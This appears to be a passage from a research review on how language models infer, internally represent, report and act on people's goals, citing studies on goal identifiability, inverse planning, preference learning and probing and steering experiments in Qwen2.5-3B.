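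With strong enough assumptions, the ambiguity largely disappears. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof that an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything relevant, can choose the situations the agent faces, and knows that the agent always makes the best choice and will behave consistently in new situations. Someone reading a text has none of these advantages. The paper also cites a 2025 proof that mistaken beliefs limit what an observer can infer. If Maya walks to a fridge because she wrongly believes it contains milk, an observer who doesn't know about that belief may misjudge what she is looking for.

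The flight experiment succeeded partly because it assumed perfect choice and its simulated users were designed to always choose the flight they valued most. Weaker assumptions can help when perfect choice isn't guaranteed. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combined a language model with an explicit account of how people plan. On 300 scenarios about somebody searching an apartment, the combination inferred the person's goal more accurately than GPT-4 alone.

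These replies make it plausible that a text predictor could learn to infer goals about as well as people do, since it can learn people's shared assumptions from what they write. They don't show that those assumptions are correct. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. A model trained on text from both countries could learn both kinds of explanation. To predict well, it would need to know which explanation a given writer would offer, but it wouldn't need to know which one is true.

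### Representing, reporting and acting on a goal

Suppose a user writes, "Here's the story I'm putting in my portfolio." The user probably wants criticism. A model represents this goal if its internal activity contains that information in a form that can affect its output. It reports the goal if it answers "criticism" when asked what the user wants. It acts on the goal if it criticizes the story. Experiments on goals differ in which of these they measure, so their scores are not comparable.

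Sikes and Sreedharan measured reporting by having models list a person's goals. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured both representation and action. They used each model's internal activity to estimate what it had learned about the user's preferences, then calculated the recommendations that would follow. The model tuned on real choices had learned more about users than its recommendations reflected. Giving it the other tuned model's internal beliefs improved its recommendations, but they were still worse than that model's, so its beliefs were worse and it also used them less well.

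*They Infer What You Meant* found a larger gap in Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models that offered feedback to people who only wanted recognition. By layer 24, a classifier could identify the sender's wish perfectly from the model's activity. Altering the activity at that layer raised the share of replies that respected a wish for recognition only from 65 to 67 percent, while altering it at layer 28 raised the share to 100 percent. The information was evidently present before it could influence the reply, although the paper notes that this delay may also be common for information that models do use.

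Telling the same model outright what the sender wanted raised the figure from 65 to 93 percent. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45 percent, apparently because the instruction pushed the model to be helpful and so to offer more feedback.

How a model should act on a writer's goal also depends on what the model is for. A base model that infers the aim of a half-finished scam email will predict more of the scam, because the writer would continue it. An assistant that makes the same inference should warn the recipient. Both need to recognize the scammer's goal, but only the base model's response follows from training on prediction.
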